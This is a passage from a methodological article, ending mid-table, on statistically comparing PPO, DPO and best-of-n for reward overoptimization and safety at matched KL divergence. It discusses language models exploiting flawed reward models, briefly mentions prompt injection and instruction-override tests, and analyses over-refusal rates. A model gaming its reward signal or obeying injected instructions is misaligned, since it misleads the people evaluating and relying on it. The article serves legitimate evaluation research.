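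In one study, proxies that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict agreed with the gold model on human-written stories more often than proxies that give only a verdict. Yet in seven of eight comparisons, the language model trained with the verdict-only proxy reached a higher peak rating from the gold model.

The gold model is a verdict-only model. Raychev and colleagues raise the possibility that, on unfamiliar text, fine-tuned judges revert to their base models' preferences. If the gold model and the verdict-only proxies share such preferences, part of the proxies' measured advantage may reflect that similarity rather than better stories. Raychev and colleagues didn't test this, but they propose comparing the gold model with its version from before fine-tuning, on human stories and on pairs from early and late in training. Increasing agreement between the two versions on the later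 pairs would support the explanation.

Raychev and colleagues tried a second judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, on the best checkpoints from two of the eight comparisons. The gold model's ratings imply that the stories from verdict-only training would win about 69% and 82% of the time. With the second judge, they won 17 of 40 cases and 25 of 40, or 52.5% overall, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%. Shared errors would produce such a drop, but so would picking each run's checkpoint by its gold rating, and the ratings are also uncertain. Raychev and colleagues call the result inconclusive. Because the second judge is also a Qwen3 model, even a clear win would have been weak evidence of independence.

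### Length and style

If longer answers win in a reward model's training data, the model may learn to reward length even beyond the point where people prefer it. This bias affects a comparison whenever the methods produce answers of different lengths, and which method benefits depends on the run. When Dai and colleagues tracked length during training, plain PPO approached the maximum the software allowed, while PPO with a KL penalty produced shorter answers. DPO can also lengthen answers, as it did when Sun and colleagues trained Zephyr on other models' answers.

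Length can also make a judge look more reliable than it is. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examined a mathematics benchmark that pairs correct solutions written by people with wrong ones written by a model. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens, while machine-written solutions that showed every step averaged 407. Reward models' scores on these pairs explained at most about 3% of the variation in how badly the models overoptimized. When a language model rewrote the human solutions step by step, and the wrong solutions came from a variety of models, the scores explained 60–82%. A judge's published accuracy is therefore weak evidence of its reliability if the good and bad answers in the test also differ in length or format.

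Judges that evaluate one prompt at a time also cannot detect repetition across prompts. In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs, 94% of the stories from a highly rated checkpoint opened with the same line. The researcher has to measure this repetition separately, for instance by counting how many stories share an opening.

### Checks against other standards

Dai and colleagues also ran an experiment without a gold model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on a public preference dataset and used it with PPO, with a conservative ensemble of reward models, and with their own method, BSPO, which discourages tokens that are unlikely given the reward model's training data. The proxy reward rose throughout training for all three methods. The table gives win rates against the starting model.

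| | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Group of reward models, lowest score | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

PPO's score fell as the proxy reward rose, which suggests that overoptimization isn't an artefact of the synthetic set-up. BSPO did best here, as it had in the experiments with a gold model. However, PPO's score fell by only four points. The paper also describes these scores as human evaluation, but they came from GPT-4o. It has a different background from the gold model but is still a model, so we don't know whether people would agree.

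Gold reward models can be checked more strictly in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong. Kim and colleagues used best-of-n to measure how strongly 14 reward models overoptimize, once with a gold reward model as the judge and once with actual correctness. They then ranked 16 benchmark designs by how well each predicted overoptimization. For both language models they tested, the two rankings were almost identical, with only one or two neighbouring pairs swapped. A good gold model can therefore lead to the same conclusions as actual correctness. But the study compared benchmarks under best-of-n, on a task where judging is unusually easy, so it does not show whether a gold model is equally reliable for PPO and DPO.

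### When the gold model is right by definition

Defenders of the gold set-up can argue that the gold model's preferences cannot be wrong, because they define quality in the synthetic world. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) use one reward model both to label training pairs and to score the results. They argue that its scores stay valid within the set-up even if a language model learns to exploit them, although the scores would then diverge from human preferences.

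This defence works for questions about how well methods optimize a specified target from imperfect information, such as whether PPO needs more KL than best-of-n to reach its peak, provided that every method's labels come from that target. In the worked example, the shared error then counts as part of the target, and 2.12 is the real gain. The defence fails if people labelled the training data and the gold model only scores the results, or if the conclusion is about which answers people would prefer. Even a valid synthetic result may overstate how well real training would work, since a small reward model can probably learn to match a larger model from the same family more easily than it can learn to match people's judgments.

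Yang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a second evaluator and counted a language model as having exploited the gold model if its gold score rose while its GPT-4 score fell. This rule misses inflated gold scores when the GPT-4 score doesn't fall. In the worked example, true quality also rises, so the rule would not flag the gold gain, even though it is 50% too high.

### A procedure for judging quality

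For claims about human preferences, a sensible approach is to have models judge every checkpoint and people check a sample from every method.

1. Before looking at any results, choose a main judge and a second one from another developer. Neither should share a pretrained model with the reference model or the proxy, or with the models that wrote or labelled DPO's pairs. If the study also uses a gold model, report its scores separately.
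2. Show each judge every pair in both orders, and count a tie if the verdict changes with the order. Compare the methods again on answers of similar length.
3. Include a task with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and compare the judge's verdicts with the correct answers for each method.
4. Choose several KL levels for human checks, such as 2, 5 and 10 nats. At each level, draw 200 test prompts and have three people compare every method's answer with the reference model's, without knowing which is which. Four methods at three levels need 7,200 judgements, or about 360 hours at three minutes each.
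5. Report how often the judge agrees with the majority of annotators, separately for every method and KL level. Beside it, report how often the annotators agree with one another.
6. Report the direction of the disagreements as well as their number.

A judge can be reliable near the reference model and fail further away, so it should be checked at more than one KL level. The prompts used for checking should also match those of the main test. Wen and colleagues found that in best-of-n experiments, a reward model's accuracy on mathematics predicted mathematical results fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.61, but the correlation was only 0.24 to 0.34 for its accuracy on other kinds of prompts. They also found that agreement among the highest-scoring answers mattered most for PPO, while agreement in the middle and lower ranges mattered more for best-of-n. Unlike a single figure for all methods,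 human checks on each method's own answers cover the range that the method reaches.

The direction of the judge's errors matters because a judge can agree with people equally often on two methods and still favour one of them. Suppose the judge disagrees with people on 60 of 200 comparisons for PPO and 60 of 200 for DPO, so agreement is 70% for both. For PPO, 45 of the errors favour the trained model and 15 favour the reference model, which makes the judge's win rate 15 points too high. For DPO, the errors split 30 to 30, so the win rate is correct. If the judge puts PPO ahead by 10 points, people would put DPO ahead by 5.

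The checked sample can also correct the curve. The researcher takes the judge's win rate on all the test prompts and adds the human win rate minus the judge's win rate on the checked prompts. This helps only if the judge agrees closely with people. At 90% agreement, the correction makes 200 human comparisons about as informative as 500 would be alone. At 70%, it is slightly less precise than using the human win rate alone. The paper should then base its ranking on the KL levels that people checked.

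## Choosing safety measures that can still tell methods apart

If a safety test is too easy, it can't show whether methods differ in safety, even when a study matches KL divergence, tuning, data and judges. Suppose PPO, DPO, rejection sampling and best-of-n all produce models that answer 0% of the harmful requests in a benchmark at 5 nats. If the requests are so blatant that every model refuses them, the result would be the same whether or not the methods differ, so it isn't evidence that failures depend on the amount of optimization rather than the method.

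A measure is saturated when nearly all models score close to its lowest or highest possible value. The harmful-answer rate is at its floor when no model fails and at its ceiling when every model does, which can happen with an extreme stress test. Many developers report the share of harmless answers instead, so a score of 99.9% in their tables means a harmful-answer rate of 0.1%.

### How many prompts a difference needs

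For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of prompts per method is about

$$n=7.85\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true failure rates. Giving both methods the same prompts usually lowers the number somewhat.

| True failure rates | Prompts per method |
|---|---|
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
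| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 20% and 40% | 80 |
| 98% and 99% | 2,300 |

One method fails twice as often as the other in each of the first four rows, but the number of prompts needed varies by a factor of 300. Many safety benchmarks have only a few hundred prompts, which is enough to detect a doubling of the failure rate from 20% but not from 1%.

A score of zero failures also leaves a lot of uncertainty. If a model's true failure rate is $p$, it gives 200 harmless answers with probability $(1-p)^{200}$, which is 5% when $p$ is 1.5%. So a model with no failures in 200 prompts could still have a true rate of about 1.5%. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3 divided by the number of prompts. Two models with true rates of 0.1% and 0.5% would both show no failures on 200 prompts 30% of the time, although one fails five times as often.

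Adding prompts doesn't help if the judge's errors outnumber the real failures. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers turns true failure rates of 0.1% and 0.5% into measured rates of 1.1% and 1.5%. The fivefold difference then looks like a 1.4-fold difference.

### A comparison with some scores at the floor

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO, DPO, KTO, ORPO and best-of-16 on safety, generalization and diversity. All methods started from the same instruction-tuned LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, and the preference data mixed general and safety examples. A 70-billion-parameter model judged the answers.

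The table shows how often each model gave harmful answers to harmful requests from three datasets, and how often it refused neutral requests from AlpacaEval, all at temperature 1. The safety training data came from PKU-SafeRLHF.

| | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor | Neutral requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% | 1.4% |
| Best-of-16 | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% | 1.5% |
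| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% | 1.7% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% | 0.9% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% | 5.2% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% | 2.2% |

On DataAdvisor, PPO and DPO gave about 20 and 24 harmful answers to 1,000 prompts, which is too close to rank them. The judge also disagreed with human annotators on 1.6% of safety verdicts, so a large part of these failures could be judging errors. BeaverTails leaves more room for a difference to show. DPO's lead of 6.9 points there is too large to come from the choice of 700 prompts alone, although it could still reflect variation between training runs.

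Janiak and colleagues combine three measures into one safety score: harmful answers, a broader harmlessness rating and refusals of neutral requests. On PKU-SafeRLHF, all four trained methods scored between 93% and 99%.

| | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 91.7% | 98.0% |
| PPO | 86.2% | 98.4% |
| KTO | 80.3% | 77.3% |
| ORPO | 71.2% | 69.4% |

The published scores closely match a simple average of the three measures. Almost no model refuses neutral requests, so a third of the score is near its limit for every method, which compresses the differences between methods. The starting model gets 39% on DataAdvisor despite answering 91% of the harmful requests. A model that refused every request would get about 67%, well above best-of-16's 51%.

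Of the other two dimensions, overall diversity barely differed between the methods, while safety carried over to new datasets much better with DPO and PPO than with KTO and ORPO.

### What the KL cap does to that comparison

For PPO, Janiak and colleagues tuned only the KL penalty. They kept KL divergence below 6 because refusals of harmless requests rose steeply at higher values. They ran DPO, KTO and ORPO with fixed settings and give no KL values for them. The DPO model may have moved much further from the reference model than the PPO model did, and this may explain its lead on BeaverTails.

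The cap limits PPO's false refusals but probably raises its rate of harmful answers, because a model that refuses more often usually refuses more harmful requests too. PPO's false-refusal rate is partly a result of this tuning, which DPO didn't get, so the two methods' false-refusal rates can't be compared directly. Even with the cap, PPO refused more neutral requests than any other method at temperature 1, although its rate at temperature 0.1 was only 0.9%.

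Best-of-16 was limited even more by its KL divergence, which is at most 1.84 nats. Cutting the harmful-answer rate on DataAdvisor from 91.3% to PPO's 2.0% takes at least 2.3 nats, and no method could have got below about 11% with 1.84. Best-of-16 therefore couldn't have matched PPO on DataAdvisor with any reward model, so its high failure rate doesn't show that it is less safe at equal KL.

The steep rise in false refusals still suggests that this measure responds strongly to optimization, so plotting it against KL for every method could show whether PPO is unusual.

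### Benchmarks that current models have saturated

Developers of the largest models have been retiring safety tests for this reason. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) reports 99% to 100% safe answers for four models on its standard refusal test. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), the company's standard test of requests for disallowed content "no longer provides a useful signal" of small changes. OpenAI planned to stop publishing that test and introduced a harder set of longer conversations.

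OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) drops two prompt injection tests that recent models had saturated. In prompt injection, text that a model reads contains malicious instructions. In a separate test of whether users can override a developer's instructions, Astra resisted 99.99% of attempts.

Anthropic's July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 compares five models on single requests that threaten child safety. Four gave harmless answers every time, and the fifth did so 99.95% of the time. On a broader set covering 16 policy areas, the five models scored between 96.3% and 97.5%.

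Small open models, which most studies of PPO and DPO use, can reach the limit too. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports scores for eight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on direct requests from *AdvBench*, an older public set of harmful requests. Four of the models, including Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen3-8B, gave safe answers at least 99% of the time, while DeepSeek-7B-Chat did so only 54.8% of the time. Whether a benchmark is saturated therefore depends on the model, so a researcher has to check it with the reference model of the planned study.

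### Graded scores

If a judge gives only yes-or-no verdicts, a vague hint and a complete set of instructions count as the same failure. Suppose two methods each answer 20% of harmful requests, but the judge rates the severity of these answers 2 out of 10 for the first method and 8 out of 10 for the second. The failure rates are equal, but the average severity over all requests is 0.4 for the first method and 1.6 for the second. About 60 prompts per method would be enough to detect this difference.

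The severity of violations can also change how we interpret a result. In the GPT-5 card, one model did significantly worse than its predecessor on sexual content involving exploitation, but OpenAI's reviewers found that its violations were low in severity.

The numbers on a severity scale are somewhat arbitrary, though, and an average can obscure a rare severe failure among many mild ones. It helps to report both the average and the share of answers above a fixed severity. Grading by severity doesn't solve a floor problem, because a test on which every answer scores 0 still can't tell the methods apart.

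The judge also has to rate an answer's content, not just check for a refusal. In the AdvBench comparison, Pangu-Embedded-7B-Think explicitly refused in 86.2% of its answers, but only 75.0% were safe, so at least 11% of all its answers must have combined a refusal with unsafe content.

### Harder and longer tasks

Harder tests can reveal differences that direct requests no longer show. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), most leading models had failure rates near zero on direct requests, though one failed 11.67% of the time. Their failure rates differed widely under stress tests. In cybersecurity stress tests described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor refused 59%.

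The source of the hard prompts can bias the comparison. OpenAI built its harder set around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it generated some stress tests by attacking earlier models, so it expects those models to score lower. The same can happen with PPO and DPO. Suppose each fails on 10% of prompts, and they share half of those failures. On a set built from PPO's failures, PPO would fail every time and DPO half the time, even though the methods are equally safe. Taking equal numbers of prompts from each method's failures removes DPO's advantage, but the failure rates are still much higher than in ordinary use.

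Longer conversations also move scores away from 100%. In Anthropic's child-safety tests, the same five models that scored 99.95% to 100% on single requests behaved appropriately in only 86% to 89% of longer conversations. But the margins of error were 3 to 5 points, so the tests were still too imprecise to rank the models. Telling 86% from 89% would take about 1,900 conversations per model.

On long tasks that require software tools, a low harm score can also mean the model lacks the skill to do harm. *MCP-SafetyBench* (2025) warns that its task scores under attack combine the effects of the attacks, refusals and each model's own weaknesses. A heavily optimized PPO model might fail at a harmful task because training damaged its ability to use tools, and would then look safer than the DPO model. Giving both models harmless tasks of the same kind and difficulty shows whether this has happened.

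### Measuring probabilities instead of counting failures

A model that refuses a request once may still answer it one time in fifty. Sampling many answers per prompt reveals this and gives each prompt a probability of a harmful answer instead of a single verdict. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) tests GPT-4o mini this way on 100 harmful requests. It starts from the weak assumption that a model either almost always or almost never refuses a given prompt, and updates that assumption as answers come in.

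Probabilities also show how a method's failures are distributed across prompts. A model that fails 1% of the time on each of 100 prompts has the same average as one that fails 10% of the time on ten prompts and never on the rest. The second model has a more serious problem with those ten requests, which sampling one answer per prompt would rarely reveal. As with KL estimates, though, sampling more answers per prompt is not a substitute for testing more prompts.

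For best-of-n, the researcher can draw a large pool of answers from the reference model, sort them by proxy score and label each as harmful or harmless. The same weighting formula used for the expected gold score then gives the probability of a harmful answer for every $n$ up to the size of the pool.

A faster test is to calculate the model's probability of writing a specific harmful answer. This takes a single pass through the model and can measure probabilities far too small for sampling to detect. But a method can make one wording rarer while other harmful answers become more common. DPO can lower the probability of both answers in its training pairs, so it may look safer than it is if the tested answer resembles those pairs. Evaluations should therefore also check sampled answers.

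### Estimating rare failures

Rare failures add so little to KL divergence that two methods at 5 nats can have very different rates of them. These failures still matter when a model has millions of users. If each of 100,000 requests has a one-in-100,000 chance of a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate such risks by extrapolating from the worst prompts in a smaller test. The procedure has four steps:

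1. Take several hundred prompts of one kind and estimate the probability $p$ of the harmful behaviour on each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$, which spreads out very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Fit a straight line, $\log S=a\psi+b$, where $S$ is the share of prompts that score above $\psi$.
4. Extend the line to $S=1/n$ to predict the worst prompt among $n$, which has the score $\psi=-(\log n+b)/a$.

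The paper prints this last formula with a minus sign before $b$, which doesn't follow from the line it comes from.

In a hypothetical example, the worst of 100 prompts has a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1% chance. This means $-\log p$ falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If the trend is a straight line on log-log axes, $-\log p$ falls by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, so the worst of 10,000 should have about a 4.6% chance, and the worst of 100,000 about 13%.

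Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. They mostly measured the probability of a specific harmful answer. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and underestimated it 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), compared with about 250 (2.4 orders of magnitude) for a simpler method that fits all the prompts instead of only the worst ones.

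Predictions were closer in a smaller test that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, where they were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. That test covered only behaviours that none of the first 100 prompts had elicited with a probability of 50% or more.

These errors matter more when comparing methods than when giving a rough warning before release. If the forecast for PPO is five times the forecast for DPO, the difference could easily be forecasting error. Using the same prompts for both may cancel some of the error, but this needs testing with repeated sets of prompts. The fit also depends on only ten prompts, so there isn't enough data to fit the line when sampling finds fewer than ten prompts with any harmful answers.

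The forecasts assume that later requests resemble the test prompts and that users don't adapt to the model's refusals. They are most useful as a second measure, when ordinary failure rates are near zero and the researcher has enough compute to sample 100 or more answers per prompt.

### Pairing harmful answers with false refusals

A model that refuses everything has a harmful-answer rate of zero, so every safety measure needs to be paired with a measure of needless refusals. OpenAI's refusal tests in the o1 system card measure both. On the standard set, all four models gave 99% to 100% safe answers and answered 90% to 93% of the harmless requests, so differences between the models could show up more easily in the second measure.

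The harmless requests have to look risky, or the false-refusal rate will saturate too. Janiak and colleagues used neutral prompts, and most of their models refused fewer than 2% of them. XSTest, a public prompt set that OpenAI uses, includes questions such as how to kill a Python process, where "kill" only means stopping a program.

Even requests on sensitive topics can become too easy. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reported false-refusal rates of 0.08% and 0.05% for two models, with margins of error larger than the rates. The five models in Anthropic's July 2026 comparison refused between 0.01% and 0.59% of requests.

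A comparison should report the rate of answering harmful requests separately from the rate of refusing harmless ones, because an average depends on how much weight each error gets. Suppose that at 5 nats PPO answers 4% of harmful requests and refuses 12% of harmless ones, while DPO answers 7% and refuses 3%. PPO is more cautious, but neither method is better on both measures. If DPO instead answered 3% and refused 3%, it would be safer than PPO without being less helpful. OpenAI plots safety against helpfulness this way for Astra and reports that Astra improved on both compared with earlier models.

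### A pilot test

A small pilot shows which measures can detect a change before the researcher pays for the full comparison.

1. List the candidate measures and pair each set of harmful requests with similar harmless ones. Set aside 200 prompts from each set for the pilot, and don't reuse them in the final test.
2. Run the reference model and one heavily optimized model, such as a PPO checkpoint at the highest KL divergence in the study. With 200 prompts, the pilot can usually detect a rise from 2% to 8% or from 20% to 32%.
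3. Mark for removal any measure that doesn't separate the two models. If both are near a limit, try a harder version first.
4. Before dropping a measure, test a heavily optimized model from another method. DPO may cause a failure that PPO doesn't, and a pilot with PPO alone would discard the measure that shows it.
5. Test a checkpoint at each KL level of the planned comparison. A failure that appears only at 20 nats will still be at the floor at 5.
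6. Have people check the flagged answers wherever the failure rate is below about 5%, since many of them may be judging errors.
7. Calculate the final number of prompts from the smallest difference between methods that matters, which is usually smaller than the change the pilot found. If failures rise from 10% to 30% over a whole run, two methods at equal KL might differ by 15% to 20%. Detecting that takes about 900 prompts per method.
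8. Fix the list of measures before comparing the methods, and publish the pilot scores of those that were dropped.

If every version of a measure stays at the floor or ceiling of its scale, the paper should give the upper bound on the failure rate and call the comparison inconclusive. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic tested whether its Mythos 5.1 model could run influence campaigns and classified the result as inconclusive. The score fell within the range associated with one of the company's risk thresholds, but the test appeared saturated and used simulated targets. A claim that two methods are equally safe needs an equivalence test on a measure that could have shown a difference.

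## Testing whether methods differ at equal KL

Each training run gives a series of checkpoints, each with a measured KL divergence and failure rate, and best-of-n gives one such point for each $n$. To compare the methods, a researcher has to choose KL values that every method reached, estimate each method's failure rate at those values, and work out how large a difference chance alone could produce.

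### The KL range that all methods cover

The shared range ends at the highest KL that every method reaches. Best-of-n often sets this limit because it reaches only about 6 nats with 1,000 answers per prompt and about 10 with 60,000, while PPO can go far beyond that. A short DPO run can also set the limit. Every seed has to cover the range. If four of five DPO runs reach 6 nats and one stops at 4, an average at 5 nats leaves out the run that stayed closest to the reference model, and that run may also have been the safest.

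Beyond the shared range, a researcher can only extend a fitted curve, and curves that nearly match on the data can differ widely outside it. Suppose a method's gain in true quality is 1.17 at 2 nats and 1.35 at 6. Gao and colleagues fitted one formula for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning, and both can fit these two points exactly. Between 2 and 6 nats, the resulting curves differ by at most 0.04. At 20 nats, the reinforcement learning formula predicts a gain of 1.1, while the best-of-n formula predicts less than 0.1.

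Gao and colleagues had the same difficulty with real data. They tried to fix the infinite slope of their reinforcement learning formula at the origin by replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$, but this extrapolated substantially worse. Their fits to the proxy score were also too low at higher KL. Extrapolation worked for their best-of-n formula, but they could confirm this only by running best-of-n at the higher KL.

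### Reading a failure rate at the chosen KL

A run rarely has a checkpoint at exactly 5 nats. The simplest remedy is to interpolate linearly between its two nearest checkpoints. If the checkpoint at 4.1 nats answers 5% of harmful requests and the one at 6.3 nats answers 9%, the estimate at 5 nats is 6.6%.

Linear interpolation is accurate only if the checkpoints are close together. Suppose the failure rate in percent is 0.2 times the square of the KL divergence, which makes it 5% at 5 nats. Checkpoints at 4 and 6 nats give an estimate of 5.2%, while checkpoints at 2 and 8 nats give 6.8%. Best-of-n hardly needs interpolation, because the formula gives 4.99 nats at $n=400$.

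The alternative is to adjust $\beta$ or the number of steps so that new training runs end at 5 nats. This produces finished models that other researchers can test. It also avoids using mid-run checkpoints, which may behave differently from completed runs with the same KL because many training schedules lower the learning rate towards the end. But training to a target takes trial and error, and it covers only one KL value.

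Training each run to a target KL can introduce a bias. If the researcher stops each run at the first checkpoint whose measured KL exceeds 5 nats, measurement noise will stop some runs too early, and their true KL will tend to be lower than the measured value. Measuring KL again on fresh samples corrects this. A reasonable compromise is to interpolate for the whole curve and train a few runs to the main KL value as a check.

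### Counting runs instead of checkpoints

Checkpoints from one run share a data order and earlier updates. If a PPO run happens to soften its refusals in the first hundred steps, later checkpoints may inherit the change. Twenty checkpoints from that run above DPO's curve are therefore closer to one observation than to twenty. Evaluating on more prompts doesn't solve this, because it only measures the same checkpoints more precisely.

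*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports a significant difference between two copies of one language model configuration trained with different seeds. The test accounted only for the choice of test examples, so someone using it to compare two algorithms could mistake a difference between seeds for a difference between the algorithms.

Side effects can vary between seeds even when ability doesn't. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) describes 25 copies of the language model BERT, each trained from a different seed. On a test of which person a pronoun refers to, their accuracy stayed close to 62.6%, but a measure of gender bias on the same test ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. The variation can be smaller. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on harmful medical advice with two seeds. A measure of how often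 the model declined unneeded power and resources fell by 12.1 points with one seed and 12.4 with the other, but two seeds are too few to estimate the variation.

For trained methods, the unit of replication is therefore the run. Each run contributes one interpolated failure rate at 5 nats, and the spread of those rates measures how much the method varies from run to run. If the standard deviation between runs is 2 points and each method has five runs, the 95% interval for the difference between two methods is ±2.9 points, even with unlimited prompts.

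Best-of-n has no training runs to repeat. Drawing new answers from the same reference model and selecting among them with the same reward model replicates only the sampling. Another laboratory could have a different reward model, so full replication means training several reward models with different seeds and running best-of-n, rejection sampling and PPO with each. This takes a lot of compute, so most studies will use one frozen reward model. Their conclusions then apply only to that reward model, and best-of-n serves as a fixed baseline with no variation between seeds.

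### How an error in KL becomes an error in harm

An earlier example gave an interval of ±1.5 nats for a KL estimate from 256 answers. If a method's failure rate rises by 2 points per nat, an error of 1.5 nats shifts its curve by 3 points at any given KL. That is as large as many differences between methods. If the errors in KL and in the failure rate are independent, the standard error of the matched failure rate is

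$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_{\text{rate}}^2+b^2\,\mathrm{SE}_{\mathrm{KL}}^2},$$

where $b$ is the slope of the curve in points per nat. With a slope of 2, a KL standard error of 0.75 nats and a failure-rate standard error of 1 point, the total is 1.8 points. Where the curve is flat, the same KL error does no damage.

Independent errors in each run's KL already widen the spread between seeds, so adding them separately would count them twice. Errors that all runs of a method share, for instance because the KL prompts happen to be unusual, don't appear in that spread and need a separate allowance. If two methods share the same error, it cancels only when their slopes are equal. If one method rises by 2 points per nat and the other by 1, a shared error of 1 nat changes the gap between them by 1 point. In a comparison with best-of-n, the error doesn't cancel at all if best-of-n's KL comes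 from the formula.

### Resampling prompts, runs and KL samples together

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends ordinary standard errors for simple averages and considers the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, necessary only for complicated estimators or sampling schemes. A failure rate interpolated at an estimated KL is a complicated estimator. The "Multi-Bootstrap" from *The MultiBERTs* resamples seeds and test examples together, and a researcher can extend it to KL:

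1. For each trained method, draw as many runs as it has, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw the safety prompts with replacement, and use the same draw for every method.
3. Draw the KL prompts in the same way and recalculate the KL divergence of every checkpoint.
4. Interpolate each run to 5 nats, average over the runs of each method, and record the differences between methods.
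5. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the recorded differences is the interval.

With only five runs per method, this interval is about a quarter too narrow when most of the variation is between runs. The proof behind the Multi-Bootstrap assumes many seeds and many examples. A t-interval based on the five values per method is safer.

Step 2 keeps the prompts paired. Methods tend to fail on the same difficult prompts, so the difference between their failure rates varies less when both are tested on the same set. If each rate has a standard error of 1 point and their correlation is 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 1 point, compared with 1.4 for separate sets of prompts.

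Resampling has to keep related prompts together. In two tests, Kaplan used six paraphrases of each question and resampled whole questions, because the six answers are not independent. Miller found that ignoring such groups made the standard error on one reading test a third of its correct size. Sampling more answers per prompt has a limited benefit. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points, but unlimited answers would only reduce it to 6.6.

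Comparing a model with itself is a useful check before comparing methods. Kaplan sampled every model twice, and on one test the 95% intervals for the difference between the two samples excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, as expected by chance. But readings of one unchanged model varied by up to about 3 points between servers. Running PPO on one server and DPO on another could therefore create a difference unrelated to training.

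### Showing that a difference is small

A test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that two methods are equally safe, because a small enough study will almost never detect a difference even when one exists. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes the same point.

To support a claim of equal safety, the researcher needs an equivalence test. It starts with a margin $m$, the difference below which the choice of method wouldn't matter. Two one-sided tests at the 5% level then try to rule out that PPO is worse than DPO by at least $m$, and that DPO is worse than PPO by at least $m$. If both succeed, the methods are equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% interval lies between $-m$ and $+m$. With a margin of 3 points, the possible results are:

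| 90% interval for PPO minus DPO | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −1 to 2 points | equivalent within the margin |
| 4 to 8 points | PPO is worse by more than the margin |
| 0.5 to 2.5 points | PPO is worse, but by too little to matter |
| −1 to 7 points | inconclusive |

The choice of equivalence margin can change the conclusion. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, 5 of 10 pairs of models were equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in the loss, and all 10 were with 0.03. The researcher therefore has to choose the margin before seeing the results. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 points, because the gap between its groups of models was 30 to 48 points, and also reports results for 3 and 7. The margin for harmful answers could be the smallest reduction in them that would make a developer switch methods.

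A study that did not fix a margin in advance can still report the largest difference that its data don't rule out. Kaplan does this and acknowledges that the 5-point reference value was not fixed before the measurements. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures exclusion bounds, not proofs of equivalence, and treats a very wide bound as inconclusive.

Li's data don't support the paper's claim that the gains from changing DPO's loss are "negligible". The published means and standard deviations give a 90% interval of about 2 to 6 points for the lead of the best variant, ORPO, so an equivalence test with a 5-point margin would have failed.

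Showing equivalence also takes many runs. If two methods are truly equal and scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across runs, it takes about 18 runs per method to have an 80% chance of showing that the methods are within 2 points of each other, even with unlimited prompts.

### Correcting for many methods and measures

Comparing every pair of four methods takes six tests. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Six uncorrected tests at the 5% level found at least one false difference in 19% of the simulations. Comparing four methods on three safety measures at three KL values takes 54 tests.

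Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%. For six tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/6, the next below 0.05/5, and so on until one fails. When Mandujano Reyes compared six real models with this correction, only three of five apparently significant differences remained significant. The correction has to cover every comparison the researcher made, including any left out of the paper. For this reason, *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies it to all pairs.

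Naming one main comparison in advance, such as PPO against DPO on one measure at 5 nats, avoids most of the loss of statistical power. It also prevents researchers from picking a favourable benchmark after seeing the results. In their robot-control and Atari study, Omi and colleagues found that subsets of the tasks as large as established benchmarks gave conflicting rankings of the algorithms.

Mandujano Reyes recommends first testing whether any of the models differ. That test compares individual models, so a comparison of methods also has to account for variation between training runs.

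### An invented comparison from table to verdict

In this example with invented numbers, a researcher tests the four methods on 500 harmful requests. Each trained method has five runs, and best-of-n answers every request five times, so there are 2,500 answers per method at each KL value. PPO, rejection sampling and best-of-n share one frozen reward model. The researcher chose in advance to compare the methods at 5 nats, with an equivalence margin of 3 points.

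| Method | Harmful requests answered at the last point | At 5 nats | Lowest and highest run at 5 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 6% (5.9 nats) | 5.5% | – |
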